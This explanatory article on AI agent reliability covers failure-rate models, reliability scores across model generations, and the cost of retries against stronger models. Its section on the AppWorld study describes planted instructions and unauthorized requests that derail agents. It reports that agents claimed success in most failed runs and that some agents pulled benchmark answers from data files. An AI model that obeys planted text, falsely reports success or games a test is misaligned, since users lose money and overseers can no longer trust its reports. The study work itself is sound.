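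Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age. The chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. At κ = 1 the failure rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for leading models lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows how much shorter the 80% and 99% horizons are than the 50% horizon under each assumption, and what this implies for a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

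| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon of this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (κ = 1) | 3.1 times shorter | 69 times shorter | 4.2 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 3.5 times | 110 times | 2.6 minutes |
| METR's average slope | 5 times | 200 times | 1.4 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 times | 1,200 times | 15 seconds |

The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed the constant rate as a simple starting assumption, now thinks that 99% horizons are probably shorter than it implies. The exact values are uncertain because they depend on the part of the curve that is hardest to measure. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ because of its wide gap, but Hamilton's fit gave it a value similar to other agents', so a single pair of horizons is weak evidence about an individual model.

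A wide gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons doesn't prove that it becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 140 minutes and its 80% horizon about 22 minutes, a ratio of more than six. On longer tasks, most of the successes come from the easy group, which makes the failure rate appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success against task length can't distinguish this from a failure rate that really falls within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can, because its difficulty stays fixed.

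The two explanations call for different remedies. If most failures occur early in a task, extra checks at the start would catch many of them. If some tasks are much harder for the agent, it will tend to fail on them again, so a stronger model may help more than further attempts.

### Errors at a few key tokens

The chain formula is also too pessimistic if most steps carry almost no risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this argument about the tokens in a model's output. They cite measurements that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connections, while the others mostly follow from grammar and nearby words. If an output has n tokens, k of them key, its chance of being correct is about

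(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and other tokens.

Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the others have an error rate of 0.001%. The output is then correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had an error rate of 1%. Most of this difference comes from having fewer errors, since the output would still be correct about 40% of the time if the same expected number of errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens.

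The argument therefore depends on how k grows. An output ten times as long is correct only 0.01% of the time if it has ten times as many key tokens, but 5% of the time if k grows with the square root of n. Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than n, and perhaps to stop growing once the important facts are settled. But the measurements they cite give key tokens as a share of the text, and if that share stayed the same in longer texts, k would grow in proportion to n. They describe their account as a synthesis of other work, and nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

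Even so, uneven risk would give designers a reason to put more effort into a few important decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle rose from 4% to 74% when it explored several options at uncertain points. They note that such redundancy fails when a model lacks a fact, because the model then tends to repeat the same mistake.

### What two years of new models changed

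*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, compared 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

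They combined their measures into scores from 0 to 1. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness compares accuracy before and after the changes, and predictability compares stated confidence with results. The overall reliability score is the average of these three. They reported safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

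Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The scores are from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Score | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
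| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Most of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, and part of that may reflect accuracy. Under the study's formula, an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. By contrast, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes.

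These scores don't measure nines, which are calculated from success rates. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, a gain of 0.6 nines. Its 80% success rate is below one nine (90%), and the test sets are too small to demonstrate many nines. Even a perfect record on τ-bench, with 26 tasks run five times each, would not establish two nines (99%).

The consistency scores also suggest how much redundancy could help. For each task, the outcome part of the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, while one that always fails on the same fifth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1. The most accurate agent scores 0.85, so its failures mostly recur on the same tasks, where voting and retrying help least.

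The first version of the study, published in February 2026, covered 14 models and 18 months. The researchers later corrected this measure, which had originally given a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a data file or from online copies of the benchmark, and blocked both. Their main conclusion stayed the same after they made these corrections and added newer models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

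Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the first version, estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of accuracy. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach this. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, whereas a straight-line extension of the current trend would reach perfect reliability in three years. That expectation, like Karpathy's rule, is a judgment, and they list it among the points they could be wrong about.

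### Retries when the surroundings interfere

An agent that works well in a clean test may fail when other people and faulty tools get in its way. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this with 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps for purposes such as email and payments. They kept each task and its correct result the same but added up to four hazards:

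- A person without authority over the task asks the agent to change it, for example by emailing a different password from the one the user chose.
- Text planted in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message suggests making a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- A tool returns an error without showing whether the agent's action took effect.

Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Thirteen models attempted each task four times. For 12 of them, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts with the hazards was lower than the single-attempt success rate without them. The table includes the exception, Qwen3.5 35B. The last column shows the share of tasks that four attempts would have solved if the attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard.

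| Model | No hazards, one attempt | Hazards, one attempt | Hazards, best of four | Best of four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% | 61.2% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% | 44.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 22.3% | 44.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 39.8% | 25.5% | 47.4% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | – | – |

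Retries recovered little because a model that accepts a misleading request once will often accept it again. Real agents might recover even less than the table suggests, since achieving the best-of-four figures requires some way to recognize a correct result. On average, 88% of failed runs with all the hazards present ended with the agent claiming success, so its own report would rarely trigger another attempt. Before any retry, the agent might also have already sent money to the wrong person.

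Lia and Dipta emphasize that the strongest models lost the most percentage points, but the five strongest lost a smaller share of their successes (50%) than the five weakest (56%). Stronger models handled unclear tool errors much better. These errors alone lowered Fable 5.1's success rate only from 96.6% to 96.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 58.6% to 38.3%. Requests from people without authority did more damage, cutting Fable's success rate to 45.6%.

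The choice of model still made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well without hazards, but Astra succeeded more than twice as often when all the hazards were present. One attempt by Astra also did better than the best of four attempts by any model given four. A designer could not have predicted this from the scores without hazards, where Astra ranked fifth. The size of the losses depends on how Lia and Dipta built the hazards. Planted instructions turned 3.6% of successes into failures when they appeared in an email, but 24.3% when they appeared in a text message.

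### Several cheap calls or one strong call

The cost of a call is the price per token times the number of tokens, so a reasoning model that uses many tokens can be expensive even if its listed price is low. Because prices change often, it is more useful to calculate the cost ratio above which several calls to a cheap model become a better choice than one call to a strong model.

Suppose a cheap model gets a short step wrong 10% of the time and a strong model gets it wrong 1% of the time. The table shows how many calls to the cheap model it takes to match the accuracy of one call to the strong model. The rows with shared errors use the beta-factor model.

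| Method | Cheap calls needed |
|---|---|
| Retry once, with a perfect and free checker | 1.1 on average |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 5 |
| Majority vote, 5% of errors shared | 7 |
| Majority vote, 10% of errors shared | No number is enough |

If a strong call costs ten times as much as a cheap one, the cheap model is the less expensive option in the first three rows, by a wide margin when it has a good checker. Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model for the Towers of Hanoi for the same reason. But if every copy of the cheap model shares a tenth of its errors, the strong model is the only one of these options that reaches 99%.

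The comparison often looks very different for an open-ended task. With all the hazards, DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 77.7% of single attempts and left 55.2% of tasks unsolved after four. If the unsolved share kept falling along the power-law curve that Meir and colleagues describe, DeepSeek would need almost 70 attempts to match one attempt by GPT-6 Astra, and something would still have to pick out the correct result. That estimate extrapolates a long way from two points, but DeepSeek would need six attempts even if the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard.

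### When each method is the better choice

Patel and colleagues try to make systems reliable by having cheap models vote, while Manrique and colleagues use better models or authoritative sources. The two approaches suit different conditions.

Redundancy can replace a stronger model when a task consists of short steps that a program can compare or check, a cheap model can do every step, and that model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. The Towers of Hanoi is one such task.

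A stronger model is the better choice when a cheaper model repeatedly misinterprets the task or relies on the wrong person, when nobody can easily check the result, or when a failed attempt does lasting harm. If the cheaper model only lacks a fact, giving it a reliable source may solve the problem for less money. Neither remedy is certain to work, since even Fable 5.1 failed on 44% of the tasks that included all the hazards.

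An agent can also use both kinds of model. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and ten are difficult decisions on which a cheap model is wrong 10% of the time and a strong one 1% of the time. On each of the other 90 steps, the cheap model is wrong once in 10,000 times. If a strong call costs ten times as much as a cheap one, the options compare as follows:

| Model used | Cost, in cheap calls | Success on the whole task |
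|---|---|---|
| Cheap for every step | 100 | 35% |
| Strong for the ten decisions, cheap for the rest | 190 | 90% |
| Strong for every step | 1,000 | At most 90.4% |

The mixed design gets nearly all of the benefit of using the strong model throughout, at about a fifth of the cost. It works only if the designer can identify the difficult steps in advance, which can be hard. A request to change a password may look routine, for example, but the agent can still fail by reading the wrong email.
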